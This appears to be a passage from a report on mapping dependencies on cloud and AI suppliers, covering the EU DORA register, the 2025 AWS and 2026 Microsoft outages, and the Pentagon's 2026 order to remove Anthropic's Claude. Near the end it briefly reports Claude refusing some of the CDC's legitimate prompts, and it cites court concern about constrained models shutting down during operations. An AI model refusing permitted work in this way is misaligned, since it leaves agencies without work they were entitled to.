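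An auditor could therefore adopt the NRC method's burden of proof and treat two AI products as identical until their suppliers document the differences that matter. The suppliers would at least have to identify the model behind each product and the company that runs it. If the models differed, the auditor would still have to test both on the same difficult cases, because no contract records which inputs make a model fail.

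## The European register of financial firms' technology suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to list their technology contracts in a standard format, along with many of their suppliers' own suppliers. Regulators collect the lists and can compare them. No government is known to require anything similar of its defense programs, so DORA is the best available test of a compulsory supplier map.

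### What a firm has to file

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) lays out the register as 15 linked tables. The main entries are:

| Subject | What the firm records |
|---|---|
| Contract | A reference number, the yearly cost and one of 19 types of service |
| Function | The activity that the service supports, whether it is "critical or important", and how many hours it can be down |
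| Supplier | An identification code, the country of its headquarters and its ultimate parent company |
| Replacement | How hard the supplier is to replace, on a four-step scale from "not substitutable" to "easily substitutable", and whether an exit plan exists |
| Position in the chain | A rank, which is 1 for a direct supplier, 2 for that supplier's subcontractor, and so on |

The firm itself decides which of its functions are critical. For each supplier behind a critical function, it must also give the date of the last audit, or enter December 31, 9999 if there has never been one.

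Four items recur across the tables and link them: the contract number, the codes for firms and suppliers, the function's identifier and the type of service. A regulator who starts with a supplier can therefore look up its contracts and then the functions that rely on them.

The register identifies suppliers by code so that one supplier isn't mistaken for two, as happens in a fault tree when an analyst gives one power supply two names. Most of the codes are legal entity identifiers, 20-character codes that each belong to one company. But a large cloud company may have subsidiaries in many countries, each with its own code, so the parent company's code is also needed to show that they are related.

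### Finding a supplier that neither firm hired

Suppose Bank A buys payment software from PayCo, and Insurer B buys claims software from ClaimCo. Their combined filings might include these three rows, with invented companies throughout:

| Firm | Contract | Subcontractor | Rank | Company it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | A-017 | CloudCo Ireland | 2 | PayCo |
| Insurer B | B-204 | HostCo | 2 | ClaimCo |
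| Insurer B | B-204 | CloudCo Germany | 3 | HostCo |

The extract leaves out the rank 1 rows for PayCo and ClaimCo. Neither firm has a contract with any part of CloudCo, and neither can read the other's filing.

The two CloudCo subsidiaries are separate companies, so a regulator who compared only the subcontractors' own codes would find no overlap. If the regulator replaces each subsidiary with its parent, the count is two firms relying on CloudCo and one on HostCo. The regulator can then use the contract numbers to identify the functions at risk, payments and claims. The same steps, applied to cyber, health and election programs instead of the bank and the insurer, would find a cloud company that all three relied on.

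The match is still only a possible common point of failure. If PayCo used two cloud companies, both would appear at rank 2, whether PayCo needed both or kept one as a backup. A fault tree would distinguish these cases with an AND gate or an OR gate, but the register has no column for the difference. The assessments of how hard a supplier is to replace also mainly cover direct suppliers, so nobody files an assessment of whether HostCo could operate without CloudCo.

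A firm must report whether it has identified an alternative to each supplier behind a critical function, but it doesn't have to name the alternative. The register might therefore not show that Bank A and Insurer B are counting on the same backup company, which might not have the capacity to serve everyone at once. That company might also rent its servers from CloudCo.

### The first filings

The three European supervisory authorities, which coordinate the national regulators of banks, insurers and markets, held a voluntary trial of the registers in 2024. They ran 116 data-quality checks on almost 1,000 registers, and only 6.5% passed them all. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, which means many registers were close to usable.

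The instructions also had errors. They tell firms to explain why a supplier is hard to replace if they chose certain answers in column B_07.01.0041, but the table has no such column. National regulators had to pass on the first compulsory registers by April 30, 2025. Almost five months later, the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2025) corrected the instructions for the field that states what kind of code identifies a supplier. Regulators rely on that field to match one filing with another.

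Such checks catch blank fields and malformed codes, but they can miss an omitted row, which is worse for finding shared dependencies. Suppose each firm has an 80% chance of listing a given subcontractor it uses, and omissions are independent across firms. A regulator comparing two firms' filings would then find a shared supplier in both only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and a supplier shared by three firms would appear in all three filings only 51% of the time.

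Joining the filings can help fix gaps in them. If two banks both buy PayCo's software for a critical function but only one lists CloudCo as PayCo's supplier, the other's filing is probably incomplete. A regulator can ask that bank about the omission, whereas the bank alone would have nothing to compare its register with.

### Choosing the critical providers

The registers also help the authorities decide which technology companies to oversee directly. CeFPro Connect, a publisher for risk managers, describes the four criteria:

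- how much damage a large outage at the provider could do to the financial system
- how important the firms that rely on it are
- how concentrated that reliance is across banking, insurance and pensions, and markets
- how hard its services are to replace

According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities started with the data in the registers, then notified the likely candidates and let them respond before making a final decision. On November 18, 2025, they named 19 companies as critical providers.

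The cloud companies on the list include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. FStech's *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA* also names IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The authorities had not added OpenAI or Anthropic by early December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

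Overseers can still examine some AI even though the register lists no specialist AI developers. Google develops its own models, and all three big cloud companies sell access to other companies' models. An overseer could therefore ask Amazon how it runs Anthropic's models for banks, but would have less standing to ask Anthropic how it trains them.

Overseers can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations, and providers can face financial penalties in some circumstances. It is uncertain how much these powers achieve. As of July 2026, the authorities had taken no enforcement action against any of the 19 listed providers (PwC Legal, 2026). Risk managers also doubt how far the powers extend to American parent companies when the list names European subsidiaries (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

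DORA has produced useful information even without enforcement. Firms must report serious technology failures, and *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) says outside suppliers caused about a third of them. A bank supervisor writing for Eurofi (2026), a forum on European financial policy, says the law has made it easier to detect the disruptions that banks routinely face. Comparing the failure reports with the registers could show whether firms whose systems failed at the same time shared a supplier.

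### Whether AI models appear in the register

None of the register's 19 types of service is specific to AI. A firm that buys access to an AI model has to record it under a broader type, such as data analysis or software as a service.

Adding a twentieth type for AI would help a regulator find the firms that buy AI directly, but not those that get it inside another product, because every supplier in a chain takes the same type as the service that the firm buys. If a bank buys customer-service software that calls an outside model, the register would list both the model's developer and the company that rents out the servers under "software as a service".

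What the register would contain depends mostly on how the model reaches the firm. Under the current rules, the likely results are:

| How the firm gets the model | What the register would probably show |
|---|---|
| It buys access from the developer | The developer at rank 1, but not which model |
| It buys software that calls a hosted model, for a critical function | The software company at rank 1 and the developer or host at rank 2 |
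| It buys the same software for a function it considers noncritical | The software company only |
| It buys software with an open-weight model inside, which the software company downloaded and runs itself | The software company and any cloud company it rents from |
| It hires a call center or translation agency that uses a model | Nothing, if the contract isn't for a technology service |

The third row follows from a deliberate limit. Firms must list a subcontractor only if it supports a critical or important function and its disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. The Commission wanted to keep the work in proportion to the risk, which is sensible when chains can be long. But the limit has the same problem as CISA's filter for high-impact links, because a model that does minor work for hundreds of banks could be missing from every filing.

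Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes separate guidelines that the European Banking Authority issued in September 2026 for banks' non-technology suppliers. A supplier that replaced its staff with an AI model could still be classed as non-technology while its clients came to depend on the model's developer.

Even a complete filing would identify only companies. The register has no column for a model's name or version, the earlier model it was built on, or the cloud region where it runs.

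### What regulators know about AI suppliers

The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries. Its report *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) studies how those regulators track AI. The report includes a case study on firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers, which it assesses by how critical, concentrated and replaceable they are. It suggests direct indicators, as well as proxy data that regulators can use when they lack a direct measure.

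The board judged that regulators were at an "early stage" of monitoring AI, and it counted dependence on outside suppliers among the risks that are especially hard to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). *Financial authorities’ AI monitoring still at an early stage, FSB tells G-20* (Roland, 2025) lists some of the obstacles. Regulators have no agreed definition of AI, their data is hard to compare across countries, they have trouble judging how critical an AI service is, and monitoring costs money.

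DORA already partly avoids the first obstacle, because a regulator can see that 200 firms list the same developer without having to define AI. Judging criticality is a more serious problem, because the rules for listing subcontractors depend on that judgment. A bank might start using a model to summarize complaints, consider this noncritical, and gradually let the same model decide which complaints staff read.

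In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that British firms named and 44% of the model providers. Models looked less concentrated than clouds, but the figures are rough because firms could name only the suppliers they knew about, and the market has changed a great deal since then.

European authorities have paid more attention to AI in 2026. On July 31, the three supervisory authorities told firms how to manage risks from the most advanced AI models. Their statement is mostly about AI-assisted cyberattacks, but in its summary, *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expects the statement to bring more scrutiny of technology suppliers and their subcontractors. In November the European Central Bank went further and urged financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers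 and to plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

The list of critical providers may change too. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in the future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, Business Quarter reports.

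Designation would let overseers ask a developer for its customer list, which might be quicker than waiting for thousands of firms to discover what their software runs on. The list wouldn't replace the register, because one customer on it may be a software company that serves 50 banks.

### The British alternative

Under a 2023 British law, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties, and the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority regulate the services that those companies provide to the financial system. The regulators' rules, which took effect in January 2025, require a designated company itself to map the people, technology and other suppliers that each of those services depends on.

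CloudCo could describe its own data centers and subcontractors far better than Bank A could, so this approach should give a more accurate picture of the bottom layers. But the regulators have to know that CloudCo matters before they can ask it for information, and a register can reveal that Bank A depends on it. By January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

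The two systems could complement each other, especially because many suppliers serve both markets. In January 2026, the European authorities signed an agreement with their British counterparts to cooperate on overseeing critical providers.

### Requiring the same of defense programs

Scale would be less of a problem for a government than for DORA, which covers 21 types of financial firm across the EU. A country might have a few hundred defense programs that use outside AI or cloud services. Filing would still take work, and European authorities now treat simpler reporting as a priority alongside better data, according to PwC Legal. A government could reduce that work by dropping many of the financial fields and asking about fewer kinds of supplier in more depth.

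It would first need the power to make contractors answer. It could write that duty into contracts for the programs it pays for, and require each contractor to get the same information from its own suppliers. DORA similarly makes firms ensure, through their direct suppliers, that the subcontractors they list have valid identification codes. For programs run by local governments or private companies, it might need a new law or conditions attached to grants.

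One office would also need permission to read all the filings. Bank regulators already collected data from every bank, but a cybersecurity agency, a health department and an election office may have no common supervisor below the head of government. If they didn't share their registers, the common dependence on CloudCo would stay hidden, even if each register was excellent.

Many agencies buy technology through a central government office, which could make every program appear to have one harmless in-house supplier. DORA addresses the same problem in banking groups. When a firm uses a service from its group's own technology company, it must list at least the first outside supplier behind that service, even if the function isn't critical. A government should copy this rule and apply it to all contractors, so that an agency can't leave out an AI model by calling its use minor.

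The filings would need columns that DORA's register lacks: the model and its version, the company that hosts it, the cloud region, and whether the program has a substitute that staff have tested. Contractors should report each change when they make it rather than once a year.

Secrecy is the hardest part of the design. An attacker with a complete register would know which company to target to disable several defenses at once, and some programs are classified. The central office could keep the combined data to itself and tell each agency only which of its suppliers also serve another program. That would be enough for the agency to start looking for a substitute, but two agencies unaware of each other might choose the same one.

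## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began in Northern Virginia and for an hour and a half stopped some customers in every other AWS region from querying their own data. Adding a column for cloud region would improve the European register, but the register would still have missed some of the dependencies that mattered in this outage.

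A region is a group of AWS data centers. According to AWS (2024), each region has at least three Availability Zones, which are far enough apart that one flood or power cut shouldn't stop them all. AWS also isolates the regions from one another, with a few exceptions, so a customer who wants more protection can run a second copy of a program in another region. Northern Virginia, or US-EAST-1, is the most popular region, according to InfoQ (2025).

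### An empty address record

When a program contacts a service by name, the Domain Name System (DNS) supplies the numerical address. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS automated their updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the automation failed.

A program called the Planner regularly wrote plans listing which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies ran independently in three Availability Zones, so that losing one wouldn't matter. Late on October 19, 2025, they interfered with one another:

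1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use and began applying it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main regional address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor, cleaning up after its own update, deleted the old plan. This removed every address from the record.

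The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

An Enactor working alone could not have caused this error. AWS had added the other copies for safety, and a fault tree showing only three Enactors under an AND gate would have made the system look very reliable.

### Twelve more hours

All times here are Pacific.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
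| 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's address disappears |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers trace the problem to DNS |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 5:28 AM | New virtual servers start again, though many requests still fail |
| 10:36 AM | New virtual servers get their network settings at normal speed |
| 2:20 PM | The main outage ends |

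The long delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management system holds a lease on each physical machine and uses the DynamoDB database to check the machine every few minutes. Leases expired while the database was unreachable, so AWS couldn't start new virtual servers, though those already running kept working.

When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 AM, after trying several other fixes, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system.

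That left a backlog of network settings for new servers. Load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, ran health checks on new equipment before its settings had arrived. The checks failed, so the load balancers took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers turned off part of this automatic removal at 9:36 AM.

A map of which services needed DynamoDB could have shown which would fail first, but not how long the outage would last. Some database clusters were unavailable until 4:05 AM on October 21, more than 25 hours after the DNS repair.

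### Taxes, call centers and security tools

Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office* reports that the outage disrupted Lloyds Banking Group and the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, and that the British government faced questions about why a fault in a US region could affect them. *What does the AWS outage mean for Making Tax Digital?* (Scott, 2025) reports that from about 9:30 AM London time, people trying to log in to their tax accounts got an error message. The tax authority was also moving firms toward digital filing with no offline alternative, which would leave them without the obvious substitute when the online service failed.

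AWS's summary describes failures in Amazon Connect, a service for running call centers. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff couldn't sign in. The summary doesn't name any emergency services, but a health agency that ran its outbreak hotline on Connect could have missed calls for much of the morning.

Security companies lost service too. Wiz, which looks for weaknesses and attacks in its customers' cloud systems, had a login outage of 5 hours and 23 minutes, according to Pingoru's *AWS Outage in US-East-1 Impacting Multiple Wiz Services* (2025). SentinelOne, which protects computers against malicious software, reported an interruption that ended about 16 hours after AWS recovered. It told customers early on that their devices were still protected (Pingoru's *Service Interruption due to AWS Outage* (2025)). If so, the part of its product that ran on customers' machines was less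 exposed to the outage than the part that ran in the cloud.

A company could lose a security tool this way even if it rented nothing from AWS. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* quotes Yogesh Badwe, security chief at the data protection company Druva, on the "cascading dependency of vendors on each other". Customers have no easy way to assess this dependency.

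### Two regions with one weak point

Some failures affected customers who had deliberately avoided running systems in Virginia. Until 1:20 AM, customers in every region who used a common kind of AWS account couldn't run queries on Redshift, a database for analyzing large amounts of data. Redshift relied on AWS's identity service in Virginia to look up which groups a user belonged to. Until 1:25 AM, some customers also couldn't sign in to the console that controls their systems in other regions.

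Suppose a health agency analyzes hospital reports on Redshift in Ireland and keeps a second working copy in Frankfurt. Before the outage, it would probably have drawn this fault tree:

```
Neither copy answers queries (AND)
├── Ireland fails
└── Frankfurt fails
```

The only minimal cut set is of order two. The true tree, if the agency's analysts used the affected kind of account, was:

```
Neither copy answers queries (AND)
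├── Ireland can't answer (OR)
│   ├── Ireland fails
│   └── Identity service in Virginia fails
└── Frankfurt can't answer (OR)
    ├── Frankfurt fails
    └── Identity service in Virginia fails
```

Writing I, F and V for the three failures:

(I or V) and (F or V) = V or (I and F)

V is now a cut set of order one, meaning that its failure alone would take down both copies. If each of the three were independently down 0.1% of the time, the agency would expect to lose both copies 0.0001% of the time, but it would actually lose them about 0.1% of the time, a thousand times as often.

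The effect of the sign-in problem depended on where a customer's main copy ran. A customer with its main copy in Virginia and a backup in Oregon might have needed to sign in to switch to the backup. Virginia's failure could then stop the main copy and prevent the switch, so it was again a cut set of order one. For a customer whose main copy ran in Ireland, a sign-in failure would matter only if Ireland also failed, so the order stayed at two.

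A second region was still worthwhile, because the customer with a backup in Oregon could have signed in after 1:25 AM and avoided nearly 13 hours of trouble in Virginia.

### What customers could have known

AWS distinguishes between a service's control plane, which creates and changes resources, and its data plane, which does the everyday work. An AWS white paper, first published in November 2022, gives the locations of the control planes that serve many regions. The control planes for the identity service and public DNS are both in Virginia.

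The default sign-in address was also in Virginia. AWS's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*, a guide based on the white paper, recommends using regional addresses instead. It also recommends creating an emergency account in advance, with its permissions attached, and locking the password in a vault. Creating the account during a failure might not work, because that requires the control plane.

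| Dependency or defect | Who could have known before the outage |
|---|---|
| Changes to accounts and permissions go through Virginia | Anyone who read the white paper |
| The default sign-in address is in Virginia | Anyone who read AWS's guidance and checked their settings |
| The system that starts virtual servers needs DynamoDB | AWS engineers |
| Redshift in every region contacts Virginia to look up user groups | Perhaps some AWS engineers, though AWS calls it a defect |
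| Two Enactors can leave an empty DNS record | Probably nobody |

The Redshift defect is the most troubling for an auditor because it contradicted the documentation. According to the white paper, the identity service's data plane runs separately in each region, so existing users should have been able to keep working. Even a customer who had read all the documentation and followed all the advice could have drawn the wrong tree.

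AWS commits to publishing a summary after a major failure, which helps customers correct their dependency maps. AWS could find dependencies on Virginia earlier by cutting a test region off from it and seeing what stops working. Customers can't run that test on AWS's internal systems, but a government could make it a condition of a large contract.

AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide after the outage, which suggests that other regions had the same timing error. Customers who used two regions therefore probably relied on the same faulty design in both, as well as on a shared identity service.

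AWS's regions for the US government have a separate identity service, so an American defense program hosted there would have avoided that dependency. But those regions still use a public DNS control plane in AWS's commercial Virginia region, which a program might need if it had to change its public address during an emergency.

### Microsoft's outage in November 2026

The best-documented comparable outage of 2026 began at Microsoft on November 12 and lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. It affected email, the Teams meeting service and the Copilot AI assistant. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) also lists Defender, a security product, and Intune, which manages an organization's devices. Ticong's *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (2026) describes concerns about whether critical security alerts were getting through. OpenAI and Anthropic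 reported trouble connecting to Microsoft 365 tools (CBS News, *Microsoft battling major worldwide outage*, 2026).

Like the AWS outage, the Microsoft 365 outage in November involved a defect that caused a failure only under certain conditions. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the defect to a July update to the servers that direct incoming traffic. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they focused on weaker machines, and the problem was worse on newer ones. In November, nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was unavailable when Teams switched its traffic to them at a busy time. Each server that froze passed its traffic to the next, which then froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

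Microsoft's usual ways of undoing a recent change didn't help, because the faulty change was months old. The failure also spread through a safety measure that is normally the right response, moving traffic away from a broken server. An auditor should ask where a program's traffic goes when something fails, and who else's traffic might go there at the same time.

### The argument over using several clouds

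After the AWS outage, theCUBE Research argued that full resilience requires isolating regions or clouds from each other. A second cloud company has its own identity service and DNS automation, so neither the Redshift defect nor the Enactors' error would have affected a copy hosted there. Unlike a second AWS region, a second company also protects against losing access to one supplier.

AWS believes most customers can manage with one region. The difficulties it describes with using more are real, although it also has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from using a competitor. Many teams have to move their parts of a program together and practice doing so regularly. If one copy lags behind the other, the latest data may be lost in the switch. If the program always keeps both copies identical, each has to wait for the other, and the failure of either can stop both. This turns the AND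 gate into an OR gate and makes the second copy another single point of failure.

Spare capacity is expensive too. In AWS's example, a program that needs six servers, spread over three Availability Zones, has to rent nine to survive the loss of one zone. With two clouds, each able to carry the full load, it would need twelve. Its engineers would also have to learn two sets of tools, and a mistake in the less familiar one could cause an outage.

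A second cloud can also add shared dependencies, because some service has to direct users to the working copy and sign staff in to both clouds. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many companies regardless of which cloud they use, had a six-hour failure in February 2026. A cleanup job treated an empty value as an instruction to withdraw all the network addresses that certain customers had brought to Cloudflare, and it withdrew about 1,100 address blocks before engineers stopped it. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, notes that customers might not have recognized Cloudflare as the source.

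Hidden links between regions also exist outside AWS. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records a failure that month in several Azure regions, which affected virtual servers and the managed identities that programs use to sign in to other services. Two clouds in the same area can also face the same physical danger. In March 2026, drone strikes hit AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and a competitor's buildings nearby could have been just as exposed.

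For most single programs, the case for using two clouds is weak unless even a few hours of downtime would be very harmful. Regional sign-in addresses and a tested emergency account cost much less and remove some of the same risk.

A government with several defense programs could put each one on a different cloud, which is cheaper than running each on two. Three programs would then need three installations instead of six. One cloud's failure would still stop one program, but the other two could continue if their contractors' security tools and sign-in services didn't run on the failed cloud.

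## The Pentagon's 2026 order to find and remove one AI model

In 2026 the US Defense Department ordered its offices and contractors to stop using Claude and everything else from Anthropic. To comply, they first had to work out where they were using it, which made the order an unintended test of dependency mapping. An outage reveals dependencies by stopping whatever needs the failed service, but Claude was still working, so they had to search for them.

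### The dispute

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal and that it couldn't seek a supplier's approval for individual uses.

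On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, reportedly the first American company to receive that label. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon confirmed the formal designation on March 5.

### Asking the contractors

The search began two days before the announcement. On February 25 the department asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to assess their reliance on Claude, and it planned to ask all its major contractors, according to Axios' *Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic*. Lockheed Martin confirmed the request. A spokesperson for Boeing's defense division said it had no active contracts with Anthropic, and an executive said the two companies had once discussed a partnership but reached no agreement.

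Boeing's answer is good evidence about what it bought directly, from what the European register calls rank 1 suppliers. It doesn't show whether Boeing used another company's product that ran on Claude, or whether its subcontractors did.

A contractor that buys from several AI developers might also claim low dependence on any one of them. That claim would be more convincing if the contractor had turned one model off for a day and kept working.

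### Memos and deadlines

The deadline moved several times as the order passed down the hierarchy:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out | August 27 |
| March 6 | The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allows 180 days | September 2 |
| April 2 | Davies issues a second memo and restarts the 180 days | September 29 |
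| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | Report by August 1, remove by September 1 |

Davies's March memo (which the court dates to March 5) covered all the department's systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Davies could grant an exemption. To get one, an office had to show that it was supporting a mission-critical activity with no viable alternative and submit a plan for reducing the risk.

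*Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that officials were to start with critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. The systems where removing Claude was most urgent were therefore also the most likely to qualify for an exemption.

The department's contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify by the deadline that they had complied. Hegseth had at first barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the department later narrowed the ban to work on defense contracts.

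Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the April memo was almost identical to the March one but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Breaking Defense also found the new date confirmed on an official website for reporting compliance. Contractors reported their compliance through an online form hosted by Microsoft.

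The Air Force issued its order, which was less than a page long, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. The laboratory issued its notice in July, another seven weeks later, when 98 of the 180 days were gone. Some of its contractors had apparently heard earlier, but any that first learned of the dates in July had 23 days to search all their systems. The laboratory had set its deadline early to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

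Most certificates could be correct even if the search was poor. Suppose 1,000 contractors look for Claude, 100 of them have it somewhere in their products, and 60 of those find it. The other 940 certify that they have none. About 96% of those certificates are correct, yet the search has missed 40% of the contractors that have Claude. A useful form would require each contractor to explain how it had checked and would allow "we don't know" as an answer.

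### Why Claude was hard to find

The Pentagon got Claude largely through other companies' platforms, so the people using an application might not have known that it relied on Claude. Anthropic's partners included Palantir, which supplies data-analysis software to the military. Other contractors included Claude in products they sold to the government or used it to make those products.

Anthropic couldn't supply the missing information. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it couldn't directly see how the department used its models or read the prompts. Even its customer list might have named only Palantir and the other partners.

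The laboratory asked for the removal of all "products and services provided by Anthropic", and contractors could find several kinds of connection that might fit. They differ in what would happen if Anthropic disappeared:

| What a contractor might find | Would it stop without Anthropic? | Why a search might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| An application that sends text to a hosted copy of Claude | Yes, unless it can switch models | The connection may be inside a supplier's product |
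| A copy of Claude installed on a classified network | Not immediately, but Anthropic would supply no newer version | Staff reach it through another company's software |
| Software that programmers wrote with Claude as a code assistant | No | The finished code may look like any other |
| Open-source code that Anthropic published | No | It may sit several layers down in other packages |
| A work routine built around Claude | The work might slow down or contain more errors | Software inventories don't list habits |

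Alper quotes Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer who was worried about open-source code. He said most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain, and he expected a flurry of waiver requests.

An auditor checking whether defenses are independent could set some of these connections aside. A program that contains Anthropic's open-source code would keep running if the company closed, so that connection hardly matters for loss of access. But the experiments on AI-written software suggest that two defenses with code written by Claude might share its mistakes, even if neither has a live connection to it. A single question about "use" would mix these cases together, and contractors might interpret it in different ways.

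The last row of the table may take longest to fix. Staff have to disconnect each integration separately, and the replacement model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system, although a source close to Palantir told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that replacing one model with another was simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

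Kahn also worried that the people who knew Claude best, who had learned which of its answers needed a second look, might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Even with a working replacement, the program could be less reliable than before for a while.

Kahn said the military was then using Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had not connected it to weapons. An agent that carried out long tasks across many systems would presumably be harder to remove.

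### One order reaches many agencies

Loss of access can be a shared cause of failure even when every server is working. After Trump's announcement, agencies with different jobs cut off the same model. The General Services Administration immediately suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it runs for other agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said it would disable its version of Claude. DHS, which includes CISA, ordered firewall blocks to keep its staff off Anthropic's tools. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs also ended or suspended their use.

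The health department's March 2 advice to employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" was good, but it came three days after the president's order.

There is no public evidence that any cyber or health defense failed as a result, and much of the use may have been staff asking a chatbot for help. The blocks also wouldn't necessarily have exposed deeper dependencies, because a DHS firewall that stops employees from opening Claude doesn't stop a contractor's server elsewhere from sending text to it.

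Suppose, though, that a cyber program and a health program both needed Claude, and each kept a backup copy with a second cloud company. The backups would have protected them against an outage like Amazon's, but not against the order, which applied to Claude on every cloud. In a fault tree for losing both programs, "the government forbids Claude" would be a cut set of order one. Only another model, already approved and tested, would have removed that single point of failure.

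Unlike the victims of an outage, the Defense Department had six months' notice, so it could move its programs one by one and keep the old model running until the new one worked. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A sudden loss could have left those users without a replacement for weeks.

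An agency can also lose part of its access to a model. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC thought the limits were malicious. But refusals that come from a model's training could affect every agency that asks similar questions, even while the provider's status page shows the service working normally.

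### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the two designations went to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin reviewed the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found no sound basis for the claimed risk. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans, but left the department free to choose another vendor lawfully, as MeriTalk reported.

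On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That case arose under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. The majority considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's restrictions and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

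Both rulings could stand at once because they involved different laws, but the judges also saw the facts differently. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The appeals court gave more weight to Hegseth's judgment that the restrictions themselves were dangerous, and cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because they were reluctant to manage the department's AI purchases during a war.

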